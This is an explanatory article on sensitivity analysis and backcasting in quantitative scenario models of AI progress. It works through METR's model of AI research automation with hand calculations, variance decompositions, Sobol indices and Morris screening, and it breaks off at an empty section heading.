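# Sensitivity analysis and backcasting in quantitative scenario models of AI futures

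## What a scenario model of AI is and what can be asked of it

A quantitative scenario model of AI is a set of equations that turns stated assumptions into a path over time, without any claim that the path will happen. The assumptions may concern the growth of computing power, the returns to research or government policies. The path may be the share of AI research that AI systems do each year to 2040, or the size of the economy. Sensitivity analysis measures how the path changes when the modeller changes the assumptions or the equations. Backcasting, which came out of energy planning, starts from a chosen future and works backward to the conditions and steps that lead to it.

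Such models increasingly shape what investors and governments expect of AI, but outsiders have tested few of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted the text and staff checked it. The review found that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested two of the most influential models, and it called for transparent sensitivity analyses as part of the remedy.

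### The parts of a model

A savings plan has the same parts on a small scale. Someone starts with 10,000 euros, adds 2,000 at the end of each year and earns 5% interest. The yearly deposits are an input, a series of figures that comes from outside the model. The interest rate is a parameter, a number the modeller sets. One equation links them by setting next year's balance equal to this year's balance plus the interest and the deposit. The output is the result the modeller wants to find, for example the first year-end at which the balance passes 20,000 euros. This happens at the end of the fourth year at 5% interest and the end of the fifth at 1%.

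In a model of AI progress the inputs might be the number of researchers and the stock of computing power in each year. The parameters might include the rate at which research gets harder. The equations connect research effort to better software, and better software to the automation of research tasks, and the output might be the year in which AI automates 99% of AI research. One of the smallest published examples, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters. (METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do.)

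One model may calculate what another takes as an input. METR's model takes the growth of computing power as given, so an AI boom in the model cannot pay for more chips. In GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, the wider economy feeds back into AI progress. Someone who wants to know how a boom would affect chip supply can use GATE but not METR's model, whatever numbers they put into it.

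### Ideas that most of the models share

*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company that doubles its number of chips and finds a training method that needs half the computation for the same result has four times as much effective compute as before.

*Time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes at a given success rate. If an apprentice plumber succeeds at half of the jobs that take an experienced plumber two hours, the apprentice's 50% time horizon is two hours, however long the apprentice spends on them. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR timed skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then ran AI systems on the same tasks and fitted a curve of success against human working time, which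 gives a horizon for any success rate. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as the 50% horizon times (1/p − 1)^(1/k), where k is the steepness of the curve. If k is 1, a system with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80%. The measure does not give the time an AI can work alone, and an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do everyone's working day, since most jobs are messier than the test tasks and require more background knowledge. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

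*Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. A translator who finishes ten pages a day alone and twenty with AI has an uplift of 2. METR (2026) measured uplift by timing software developers on tasks with and without AI. In early 2025 the tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift below 1. A later round suggested a speed-up, but its size is unclear because the developers and tasks with the most to gain may have dropped out of the comparison. Kwa (2026) separates the uplift on writing code from the uplift on a researcher's whole output, and both from the speed-up of a company's research as a whole. These can differ because writing code is only part of a researcher's work, and a company's research depends on computing power as well as on people.

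*Diminishing returns to research* means that each improvement takes more effort than the last. Modellers usually express this with an exponent. If the exponent is 1, software that is twice as efficient takes twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate, and if it is 0.5, about 1.4 times the effort.

A *loop* works against this, as better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The loop now has some empirical support. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November 2026 that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Many scenario models are built to estimate how strong the loop will become and how far it will offset diminishing returns.

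### How a model differs from a forecast, a survey and a story

A forecast states what will happen, usually with a probability. A scenario model produces conditional statements, for example that the output reaches a set threshold in a certain year if computing power grows at one rate and research gets harder at another. In practice the distinction can blur, because a modeller can run the model thousands of times with parameters drawn at random from stated ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation) and publish the median date. That date is a forecast only for someone who believes both the ranges and the equations.

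The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes its model's results from its forecasters' own predictions in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which gives dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, got a median of late 2030 from the model but moved it to mid-2032 in his own forecast to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that its equations leave out. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers treat even forecasts as scenarios. They point out that defence planners prepare for plausible, serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are.

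A survey collects beliefs but not the reasoning that connects them to the evidence, so a reader can't change one assumption behind an answer and see how the date changes. The answers can also depend on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference between what AI can do and what employers adopt, but even with the definition held fixed, the framing of a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

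A written story can include events, such as a theft, that few equations can represent. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, also from the AI Futures Project. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the plot, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, superintelligence follows by early 2028, and China steals the leading American system along the way. But a story follows one path, or at most a few. Convergence Analysis, a research group, defines a scenario as a combination of parameters set to particular values, often with a narrative on top, and the number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. Hua and Belfield, in a study of European competition law that the group discusses, chose features of AI development that combine into 486 scenarios. Kilian and colleagues chose fourteen features and arrived at more than 15 million. Hua and Belfield ended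 up judging the law against each feature separately. This misses any effect that depends on two features at once, which a model with equations can capture by running the combinations.

The models fall into three broad families. Compute-anchored models estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, often by comparison with the brain, and project when that much will be available. Models anchored on benchmarks or uplift, such as the 33-parameter AI Futures Model, extend a trend in measured performance to a milestone. Economic growth models, such as GATE, follow automation through the whole economy. The families overlap. For example, GATE uses an estimate from the compute-anchored family for the computing power that human-level AI needs.

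### Three questions for a model

The most common question is which parameters affect the result. One-at-a-time analysis addresses this by varying one parameter while the others stay at their central values. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the parameters together and divides the spread of the output among them.

An analyst can also look for thresholds, which are parameter values at which the model's result changes from one pattern to another. For example, doublings of AI capability come faster and faster if each one adds more research effort than the next requires, and more and more slowly if it adds less. Near the threshold between these patterns, a small change in an assumption matters far more than the same change elsewhere.

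The analyst can also begin with a desired result and find out what it would require. This is called backcasting, and in a model it means fixing the output and solving for the assumptions. The answer is often a whole set of parameter values. The edge of this set is the feasibility boundary, which separates values that allow the outcome from those that don't.

A *robust result* is an outcome that appears across every parameter setting and model structure tested. Suppose a company wants to open a new data centre in two years. It needs a permit, then a building, then a connection to the power grid. Each step takes a year and cannot start until the previous one ends, so the plan takes three years. The planners vary the budget, the price of land and the cost of borrowing, but the opening date does not change, so missing the two-year target is a robust result.

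Working backward from the two-year goal shows that meeting it requires some of the steps to overlap or take less than a year, which nobody had listed among the assumptions. A condition of this sort is a *hidden constraint*. Once the planners see it, they may find that the grid company can start digging while the builders are still at work. Two years is then enough, and the robust result no longer holds. It was "unavoidable" only in tests where the steps never overlapped.

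The pace of the building step is the number of workers times the amount each worker gets done. If the pace starts at one unit, doubling either factor adds one unit, and doubling both adds three. The two are *compounding factors*, which multiply or reinforce one another so that their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. The extra unit is an *interaction*, the part of the effect that appears only when both factors change. Whether factors compound depends on which output is measured. If the output is the time the job takes, each doubling alone cuts six months from the original twelve, and the two together cut nine, which is less than the sum. An analyst who reports that two assumptions compound therefore has to name the output as well.

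### Doubt about numbers and doubt about equations

Some of the uncertainty in any scenario model concerns the numbers, such as time horizons. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) put the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. A modeller who needs a time horizon can try a wide range of values.

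*Structural uncertainty* is doubt about which equations are right, and a wider range of values does not reduce it. When Epoch AI examined whether AI capabilities had accelerated, two separate straight lines, one for models that reason step by step and one for the rest, gave the best overall fit on three of its four measures. On any one of those measures, several upward-bending curves also fit well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Curves that fit past data similarly well can give very different projections ten years out.

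Kwa's analysis of coding shows how much a result can depend on the choice of equation. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and AI speeds up only the coding. If she needs code and her other work in fixed proportion, she can at most double her output however fast the coding becomes, because the other work still takes as long as before. If one can fully replace the other, the same numbers put no limit on her output, because she can spend the whole day coding. An analyst who used only the first equation could vary the speed of coding a thousandfold, never see an uplift above 2, and report that limit as a robust result even though it follows from the equation.

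## Choosing ranges and varying one parameter at a time

One-at-a-time analysis is the simplest test of a scenario model. The analyst chooses one output, lists the parameters, and uses the available evidence to give each a range and a central value. She runs the model once with every parameter at its central value, then runs it with one parameter at the bottom of its range and again with it at the top. She returns that parameter to its central value and does the same for each of the others. A model with eight parameters needs only 17 runs. The difference between a parameter's two outputs is its swing, and the analyst ranks the parameters by swing.

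The method is also very common. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers on the value of flexibility in large investments and found that most used it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* comes with a ranking of parameters by importance, though Epoch AI calls the ranking superficial.

*Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten steps for varying all the parameters together, and most of them also apply to varying one at a time. Two that are easy to skip are checking that the outputs make sense before calculating anything from them, and expecting to repeat the analysis. In the paper's work on river and crop models, subject experts reconsidered which parameters deserved attention after seeing the first results.

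### METR's model of research automation

Thomas Kwa wrote METR's small model in about 15 hours and published it in February 2026. METR (2026) presents it as a simpler and deliberately conservative relative of the AI Futures Model. It follows two quantities over time. One is S, the efficiency of AI software. The other is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The first equation gives the speed at which software improves:

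S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power. L is divided by 1 − f, where f is the share of tasks AI does, because people move to the tasks that remain. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as many. The exponents α and ζ set how much research speeds up with extra labour and computing power. With α at 0.21, about the middle of METR's range, a hundredfold increase in labour per task makes research only 2.6 times as fast.

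The exponent β sets the strength of diminishing returns.

The second equation turns effective compute, C × S, into automation:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The curve is easier to work with in logits. The logit of a share f is ln(f / (1 − f)), so a share of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is 1, 88% is 2, 95% is 3 and 99% is 4.6. Automation rises by one logit each time effective compute grows by a factor of e^(1/v), so a higher 1/v means slower automation. If 1/v is 2.85, the factor is about 17.

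The equations form a loop, because automation puts more people on each remaining task, which speeds up the software progress that drives further automation. Two of METR's modeling choices hold the loop back: automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and no amount of work on one task can make up for a shortage on another.

METR lists eight assumptions:

| Parameter | What it sets | Value or range |
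|---|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | Starting pace of software progress | 5x a year |
| 1/v | Slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| f in January 2026 | Starting automation | 25% to 50% |
| α / (α + ζ) | Labour's share in research | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | Combined returns to labour and computing power | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | How quickly research gets harder | 0.3 to 1 |
| L | Human researchers | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
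| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029; growth then slows from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

METR calls these values "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. The range for starting automation corresponds to an uplift between 1.33 and 2, because uplift equals 1 / (1 − f) in this model.

Five of the eight parameters have ranges. METR drew a value for each of these independently from a triangular distribution, in which probability peaks at one value and falls in a straight line to zero at both ends. The median date for 99% automation of AI research was late 2032, though mid-2032 appears further down in the same note.

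### A version to work by hand

A reader can do a one-at-a-time analysis with a pocket calculator by simplifying the model so that effective compute keeps growing at its starting rate of 5 × 2.6 = 13x a year. The natural logarithm of 13 is 2.565, so automation rises by 2.565 × v logits every year.

The central case starts at 37.5% automation, the middle of METR's range, which is −0.51 logits. The milestone of 99% is 4.60 logits. The distance is 5.11 logits, and the time to cover it is

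years = 5.11 × (1/v) / 2.565.

With 1/v at its central value of 2.85 this gives 5.7 years, so automation reaches 99% around September 2031. The analyst then moves each parameter in turn:

| Parameter moved | Fast end of range | Central case | Slow end of range | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/v (1.5 to 4.2) | 3.0 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years | 5.4 years |
| Starting automation (50% to 25%) | 5.1 years | 5.7 years | 6.3 years | 1.2 years |

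The slowness of automation matters more than four times as much as the starting point. This pattern is general, because an error in the starting level shifts the forecast date by the same amount however distant the milestone is, while an error in the rate shifts it more for more distant milestones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) similarly concludes that forecasts of time horizons far into the future are much more sensitive to the doubling rate than to a constant factor in today's level.

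The hand calculation leaves out most of the first equation. In the full model, more researchers, computing power and automation raise the growth rate of software from year to year, while diminishing returns lower it. If we step both equations forward with every parameter in the middle of its range, these effects nearly cancel at first, so effective compute still grows about 11x a year in 2028. After 2029 the supply of researchers and computing power grows more slowly, and by 2032 effective compute grows only about 5x a year. Automation reaches 99% around the end of 2032, more than a year later than in the hand calculation.

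This slowdown delays the already slow runs most, because they spend more of their time in it. A hand calculation with 1/v = 3.6 puts 99% automation in early 2033. In METR's simulations, the median reaches 2036 once 1/v goes above 3.6. The hand calculation therefore ranks the two parameters correctly but puts the late dates much too early.

### METR's own sensitivity results

METR found that the parameters 1/v and β delay 99% automation the most. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median to 2034. The hand version could not have shown the effect of β because it does not include that parameter.

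The other parameters had modest effects, including labour's share in research, even though the model is about automating labour. According to METR, labour grows quickly through automation and computing power grows quickly through investment, so shifting weight between them changes little.

Sarma and colleagues report a similar result for a larger and older model by Tom Davidson, which estimates how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it. The rate and ceiling of research automation are highly uncertain and largely determine the output of that model too. This agreement is some reason to spend research effort on measuring automation, although the two models may agree because they are built in similar ways.

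For each value of the parameter being varied, METR drew the other parameters at random from their distributions and took the median date. The 2034 date for a β of 0.9 is therefore the median of many runs. A strict one-at-a-time analysis would have held the other parameters at their central values. METR's method is better, but a reader who tries to reproduce its curve using central values will get somewhat different dates.

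METR's results also don't quite support its conclusion that a date after 2036 would need both slow automation and strongly diminishing returns. When 1/v is between 3.6 and 4.2, which is within METR's own range, slow automation alone is enough to bring the median to 2036. If the distribution peaks in the middle of the range, about one draw in ten falls between those two values.

### Choosing the output

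The obvious output for a model of this kind is a date, which depends on the exact milestone chosen. In the hand version, automation reaches 90% after 3.0 years, 99% after 5.7 and 99.9% after 8.2. Each further nine adds about two and a half years, twice the swing from varying starting automation. Automation never reaches 100%, because the logistic curve only approaches it. Two models' dates for "full automation" may therefore differ mainly because the models define it differently.

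The ranking can also change with the output. Suppose the output is the share of research that AI can do in January 2027, one year after the start. Moving starting automation from 25% to 50% raises that share from 45% to 71%, and moving 1/v from its slow end to its fast end raises it from 52% to 77%, so the starting level has a slightly larger effect. By the end of 2030, the starting level changes the share by about 2 percentage points and 1/v changes it by about 7. For a model that produces a whole path, Newman and colleagues suggest calculating the sensitivities at a series of dates, or for averages over chosen periods, depending on the question.

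The spread of results also depends on which output is measured. METR reports that by 2035 most of its runs show research output 300 to 3,000 times today's and software efficiency 1,000 to 10 million times today's. The same runs therefore show a tenfold spread in research output and a ten-thousandfold spread in software efficiency.

A planner with a deadline may prefer a probability, such as the chance of 99% automation before 2031. A single run shows only whether the deadline is met, which can hide a parameter's effect completely. In the hand version, the runs that start at 25% and 50% automation both miss a deadline at the end of 2030, so starting automation appears to have no effect. If the deadline moves to the end of 2031, only the run that starts at 50% meets it. To get a probability, the analyst has to draw the other parameters at random for each value of the one she is studying, as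 METR did, and calculate the share of runs that meet the deadline.

If nearly every run reaches the milestone before 2050, even a parameter that moves the date by five years will barely change the probability of reaching it by 2050. It is therefore usually worth reporting the date as well as the probability.

Some runs may never reach the milestone, because growth stalls or the simulation ends first. They have no arrival date, so the mean date across all runs is undefined, and dropping them biases the result. Suppose five of nine runs reach the milestone, in 2030, 2031, 2032, 2034 and 2037, and the other four never do. The median of the five is 2032, but the median of all nine is 2037 if the other four count as later than any date. Dropping runs also distorts the ranking of parameters, because when a parameter's slow values prevent arrival, the dropped runs are the ones in which it mattered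 most.

Earlier AI models dealt with runs that never reach a milestone in different ways. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which documents Davidson's model, gives a median of 3.6 years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it, but only for runs in which the second milestone comes before 2100. This is legitimate as long as the condition is stated with the number, but others often omit it when they quote the figure. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes another approach, from the Bio Anchors report, in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020. That framework lets the user assign some probability to no amount being enough. Reporting the median over all runs, together with the share that never reach the milestone, informs the reader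 about both timing and likelihood.

### Choosing the ranges

A swing is roughly the slope of the output times the width of the range, and the analyst chooses the width. In the hand version, each unit of 1/v adds two years. METR's range is 2.7 units wide, so the swing is 5.4 years. If METR had been confident enough to give a range of 2.7 to 3.0, the swing would have been 0.6 years, and 1/v would have ranked below starting automation even though nothing about AI had changed. Newman and colleagues compared seven methods on three models and found the choice of ranges "particularly critical" whichever method they used.

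METR's note records a disagreement of this sort. David Rein, a colleague of Kwa's, would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2. Using his range in the hand version cuts the swing to 4.2 years. It also moves the central case from 5.7 to 6.3 years, because the midpoint of the range is now 3.15.

The narrowest possible range is a single value. METR fixes the growth of software at 5x a year, so this parameter has no swing and can't appear in any ranking. But METR also names the measurement of software progress as one of the two key uncertainties behind its dates. If the range were 3x to 10x a year, 99% automation would take 7.1 years at the low end and 4.5 years at the high end, calculated by hand. That swing of 2.6 years is more than twice the swing for starting automation. METR also fixes the paths for researchers and computing power. Before accepting that "the other parameters have modest effects",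 a reader should check which parameters the modeller varied.

Ranges should change as evidence comes in. In July 2026 Kwa estimated from the volume of code at Anthropic that coding agents had made its researchers about 2.5 times as productive, with anything below 2 unlikely. In the February model, an uplift of 2.5 means automation of 60%, but that uplift is like having more researchers, while Kwa's estimate is of each researcher getting more done in the same time. A researcher who works 2.5 times as fast achieves at least as much as 2.5 researchers at normal speed, who lose time coordinating. Taken at face value, then, Kwa's estimate implies automation of 60% or more at Anthropic by the middle of 2026.

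By that time, automation in the hand version reaches 48% if it started the year at 37.5%, and 61% if it started at 50%. The newer evidence therefore favours the top of METR's range, or a little above it. That evidence comes from one company, though, and Kwa notes that the figure could fall to around 2 if AI writes wordier code than people do. An analyst might reasonably raise the bottom of the range and leave some room above the old top. Kwa also has computing power tripling every year, compared with 2.6x growth in the February model. Using the faster rate shortens the central case from 5.7 to 5.4 years.

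*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) describes a temptation to "massage" ranges. Honest ranges may produce an embarrassingly wide spread of results, such as a project that could bring large gains or large losses, and the modeller can hide this uncertainty by narrowing the inputs' ranges. The paper recommends that anyone auditing a model used for policy check whether the ranges have been inflated or deflated. The best protection is to write down the source of each range before running the model.

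### Steps and scales

The analyst also has to decide how to space the values she tries. For an estimate accurate to within a factor of two, such as a time horizon, equal ratios make more sense than equal steps. A four-hour horizon then gets a range of two to eight hours. With equal steps, a range that reached eight hours would have to start at zero.

The scale used to express a range can even change the central case. METR's range for 1/v runs from 1.5 to 4.2, with a midpoint of 2.85. Expressed as the growth in effective compute that each logit requires, the same range runs from 4.5x to 67x. The midpoint is then about 36x, which corresponds to a 1/v of 3.6. Using this midpoint would give a central case of 7.1 years instead of 5.7, even though the ends of the range are the same. For a multiplicative quantity, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is usually the better choice, and METR's use of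 1/v amounts to that.

Many analysts avoid these decisions by moving every parameter up and down by the same percentage. Spider diagrams, which plot one line per parameter against percentage change, require this approach. Kozlova and Yeomans object that equal percentages are rarely realistic. In METR's model, varying starting automation by 10% either way would give a range of 34% to 41%, which is much narrower than anyone's knowledge of it justifies. This method measures how steeply the output responds to each parameter without accounting for how much is unknown about that parameter.

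The usual alternative is a tornado diagram, a stack of horizontal bars that shows the swing of each parameter. Each parameter can have its own range, but the diagram uses only the two ends, so it doesn't show what happens between them. Suppose a model has a parameter for the share of computing power that a company spends on experiments. If the share is too small, the company finds few improvements, and if it is too large, little is left to train its models. Both ends of the range might give the same late date while the middle gives a much earlier one, in which case the bar would have no length even though the parameter matters. Running about five values for each parameter takes little computing time in a small model and reveals cases like this.

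### How much of the space single moves reach

The deeper objection to varying one parameter at a time is that it never tests combinations of changes. Saltelli and Annoni made this argument geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), and Saltelli and colleagues restated it in 2017.

Rescaling every parameter so that its range has length 1 turns the possible combinations of values into a square for two parameters, a cube for three, and an eight-dimensional cube for eight. The central case is at the centre of the cube. Moving one parameter from there to the end of its range leads to the centre of a face, never to a corner, where every parameter is at an extreme. All the points reached by changing one parameter therefore lie within a ball that just touches the faces.

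In two dimensions the ball is a circle that fills 79% of the square, and in three it fills 52% of the cube. For an even number of parameters n, the ball's share of the space is π^(n/2) / (2^n × (n/2)!). With eight parameters, its share is π^4 / (256 × 24), or about 1.6%. With 33, the number in the AI Futures Model, it is about 2 parts in 10^16.

Even these figures overstate how much the method covers, because changing one parameter at a time only tests points along a few straight lines through the ball's centre. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the ball "a very generous upper bound" on the space covered.

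Varying one parameter at a time misses the more extreme results at the corners, where every parameter is at one end of its range. In the hand version, changing one parameter at a time gives dates between 3.0 and 8.4 years away. If automation starts at 50% and 1/v is 1.5, the time falls to 2.7 years, and if it starts at 25% and 1/v is 4.2, the time rises to 9.3. A planner who treated the one-at-a-time results as the full range would be wrong at both ends, even with only two parameters. METR's eight-parameter cube has 256 corners, and a cube for the AI Futures Model would have more than 8 billion.

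This argument gives every combination equal weight, although most modellers think central values are more likely than extreme ones. If all eight parameters had triangular distributions that peak in the middle, roughly 30% of random draws would fall inside the ball, not 1.6%. With 33 parameters hardly any would, so the argument still holds for large models. The share of the space also doesn't measure the size of the error. If every parameter simply adds its own effect to the output, moving one parameter at a time is enough to predict every corner exactly. But METR's model, like most AI scenario models, multiplies parameters together and feeds the results of its equations back into one another.

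Varying one parameter at a time remains in use partly because the results are easy to interpret. If only one parameter changed, that parameter caused the change in the output. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) adds that a model is less likely to break down near values at which it is known to work. Saltelli and colleagues see this as a drawback, because varying all the parameters at once is a good way to find errors in the code and usually reveals some.

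METR draws the other parameters at random, so its runs go well outside the ball. Even the ball would have filled 16% of the space, because METR varied five parameters. But its chart has one curve for each parameter, and such curves cannot show whether slow automation does more harm when research is also getting harder quickly.

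## Varying all parameters together and finding what compounds

The smallest test for an interaction takes two parameters, two values of each, and all four combinations. In the hand version of METR's model, let 1/v, the slowness of automation, be 1.5 or 4.2, and let effective compute grow 13x or 5x a year. The lower rate is what remains if computing power stops growing while software keeps improving 5x a year. Starting from 37.5% automation, AI automates 99% of AI research after this many years:

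| | Effective compute grows 13x a year | Effective compute grows 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v = 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 1/v = 4.2 | 8.4 | 13.3 |

Compared with the fastest case, slow automation alone adds 5.4 years and slow growth alone adds 1.8. If the two delays were additive, the slowest case would take 10.2 years. It takes 13.3 because the delays interact, which adds about three years.

The same four numbers give a first breakdown by parameter of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If all four cases are equally likely, the mean is 7.4 years and the variance is about 15.6. Averaged over both growth rates, the wait is 3.9 years with fast automation and 10.9 with slow. Each is about 3.5 years from the mean, so the speed of automation accounts for 12.2 of the variance, or 78%. Averaged over both values of 1/v, the wait is 5.7 years with fast growth and 9.1 with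 slow, so the growth rate accounts for another 2.8, or 18%. The interaction between the two parameters accounts for the remaining 4%.

The same effect has a share of only 4% but delays the slowest case by three years because the two figures are measured from different starting points. Adding the two separate effects, each measured from the mean, predicts 12.5 years for the slowest case. That is off by only 0.8 years, and squaring makes small errors count for even less. A planner who starts from an optimistic central case and adds up the delays will be off by much more than the 4% suggests.

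The interaction also depends on whether the output is measured in years or in the logarithm of years. Slow automation makes the wait 2.8 times as long at either growth rate, and slow growth makes it about 1.6 times as long at either value of 1/v. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so on that scale the interaction is exactly zero, and automation accounts for 83% of the variance and growth for 17%. The two delays still compound in years, which is what matters to someone with a deadline. Taking logarithms would not remove an interaction in which a parameter shortens the wait in some settings and lengthens it in others.

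### Sampling many combinations

With more parameters, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws a value for every parameter from that parameter's own probability distribution. The outputs of the runs form a distribution from which the analyst can read a median, a range or the chance of meeting a deadline.

The accuracy depends on the number of runs and hardly at all on the number of parameters. If half of all runs meet a deadline, the standard error of that share is about 8 percentage points with 40 runs (the number of trajectories in METR's charts) and half a point with 10,000. But more runs don't correct a badly chosen distribution. METR draws from triangular distributions, while Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses log-uniform ones, in which a value between 1 and 2 is as likely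 as one between 2 and 4.

A simple way to look for compounding is to sort the runs by arrival date. If nearly all of the latest tenth combine slow automation with steeply diminishing returns, while many of the earlier runs have only one of the two, the pair is worth studying.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, extend the division of variance to any number of parameters. According to Kozlova and Yeomans, they are the only variance-based method that studies of real options use. For an output Y and a parameter Xᵢ, the first-order index is

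Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when Xᵢ has a given value and everything else varies. The index is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if we learned only the true value of Xᵢ. Comparing the indices can help decide which parameter to measure next.

The total index starts from the opposite situation, in which everything except Xᵢ is known:

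Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all parameters except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

A parameter's total-order index is the expected share of the output variance that would remain if every other parameter were known. If it is close to zero, the analyst can fix the parameter at any value in its range with almost no effect on the output variance. A low first-order index does not justify this, because the parameter may matter only in combination with others.

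When the parameters are independent, Tᵢ − Sᵢ is the share of the variance that comes from interactions involving Xᵢ. In the two-by-two example, 1/v has a first-order index of 78% and a total index of 82%, while growth has 18% and 22%. The total indices add up to 104% because both include the 4% from the interaction between 1/v and growth.

The standard way to estimate both indices is the pick-freeze design. The analyst draws two tables of random parameter values, A and B, with N rows each. For each parameter, she then copies A and replaces that parameter's column with the one from B, keeping the other columns frozen. Half the average squared difference between the outputs of matching rows in A and the copy, divided by Var(Y), estimates the parameter's total index. The first-order index also uses the runs from table B. With k parameters, the design takes N × (k + 2) runs, or 7,000 for METR's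 five varied parameters and 1,000 rows.

An analyst who already has ordinary Monte Carlo runs can estimate first-order indices more simply. She sorts the runs by one parameter, splits them into 20 equal groups, averages the output in each group, and divides the variance of those averages by the total variance of the output.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applied Sobol indices to a model of AI research with six uncertain inputs, running it 200,000 times. The model gives a yes or no answer to whether AI progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips and researchers. For the answer to be yes, AI's efficiency (research done per unit of computing power) and the share of tasks it can do must both grow fast enough.

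Efficiency growth has a first-order index of 45%, growth in research inputs has 11%, and the other four inputs have 2% or less each. The six indices add up to 61%, so interactions account for the other 39%. Tadepalli reports that learning the five inputs other than efficiency growth would together remove 24% of the variance. The remaining 76% is the total index of efficiency growth. That total is 31 points above its first-order index, so much of its effect on the outcome depends on the other inputs. This is expected with a yes-or-no output, because faster efficiency growth changes nothing in a run where the other condition fails.

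These indices depend on the parameters' ranges just as much as the swings in a one-at-a-time analysis do. The first condition uses the ratio between the growth of efficiency and the growth of research inputs, so a 10% error in either has about the same effect. Efficiency has the larger index mainly because its range spans almost a factor of five, while the range for research inputs spans less than a factor of two.

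### Morris screening

Sobol indices may take too long to compute for a model that takes hours to run. In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a method that needs fewer runs. The analyst starts from a random combination of values, moves one parameter by a fixed step, and records the change in the output. She leaves that parameter at its new value and moves the next one. After every parameter has moved once, she starts again from another random combination. Ten such rounds take 90 runs for a model with eight parameters and 340 for one with 33. The pick-freeze design with 1,000 rows would take 35,000 runs for the larger model.

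For each parameter she then calculates the average size of the changes and their spread. A small average means she can probably ignore the parameter. A large spread means the parameter's effect depends on the starting point. In the two-by-two example, slowing automation adds 5.4 years when effective compute grows 13x a year and about 8.5 when it grows 5x. The method cannot distinguish an interaction from a curved response to a single parameter, and it does not give each parameter's share of the variance. It is mainly useful for reducing a long list of parameters to the few that deserve a full analysis.

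### Does a late date need two things to go slowly?

Kwa remarks that a date after 2036 would take both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. This conflicts with METR's result that a 1/v above 3.6 is enough on its own. Varying automation speed and diminishing returns together shows where the remark holds.

Stepping METR's full equations forward with the other parameters in the middle of their ranges gives these dates for 99% automation, where a higher β means that research gets harder faster:

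| | β = 0.65 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v = 2.85 | End of 2032 | Late 2034 |
| 1/v = 3.4 | Early 2035 | Spring 2037 |
| 1/v = 4.2 | Early 2038 | Early 2041 |

Kwa's remark fits the middle row. With 1/v at 3.4, slow automation and a β of 0.9 push the date past 2036 only in combination. In the bottom row, slow automation is enough by itself. Even a β of 1, the top of METR's range, only moves the date to mid-2035 if 1/v stays at 2.85, so steep returns are never enough on their own. It would be more accurate to say that a date after 2036 needs slow automation, and that steep returns reduce how slow it has to be.

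Measured in years, the two delays compound. Raising β to 0.9 adds a little under two years in the top row and about three in the bottom row. But it lengthens the wait by about 25% in each row, so here too the interaction nearly vanishes on a logarithmic scale. As a rule of thumb for the full model, a reader could multiply the proportional delays instead of adding the years.

### Parameters that move together

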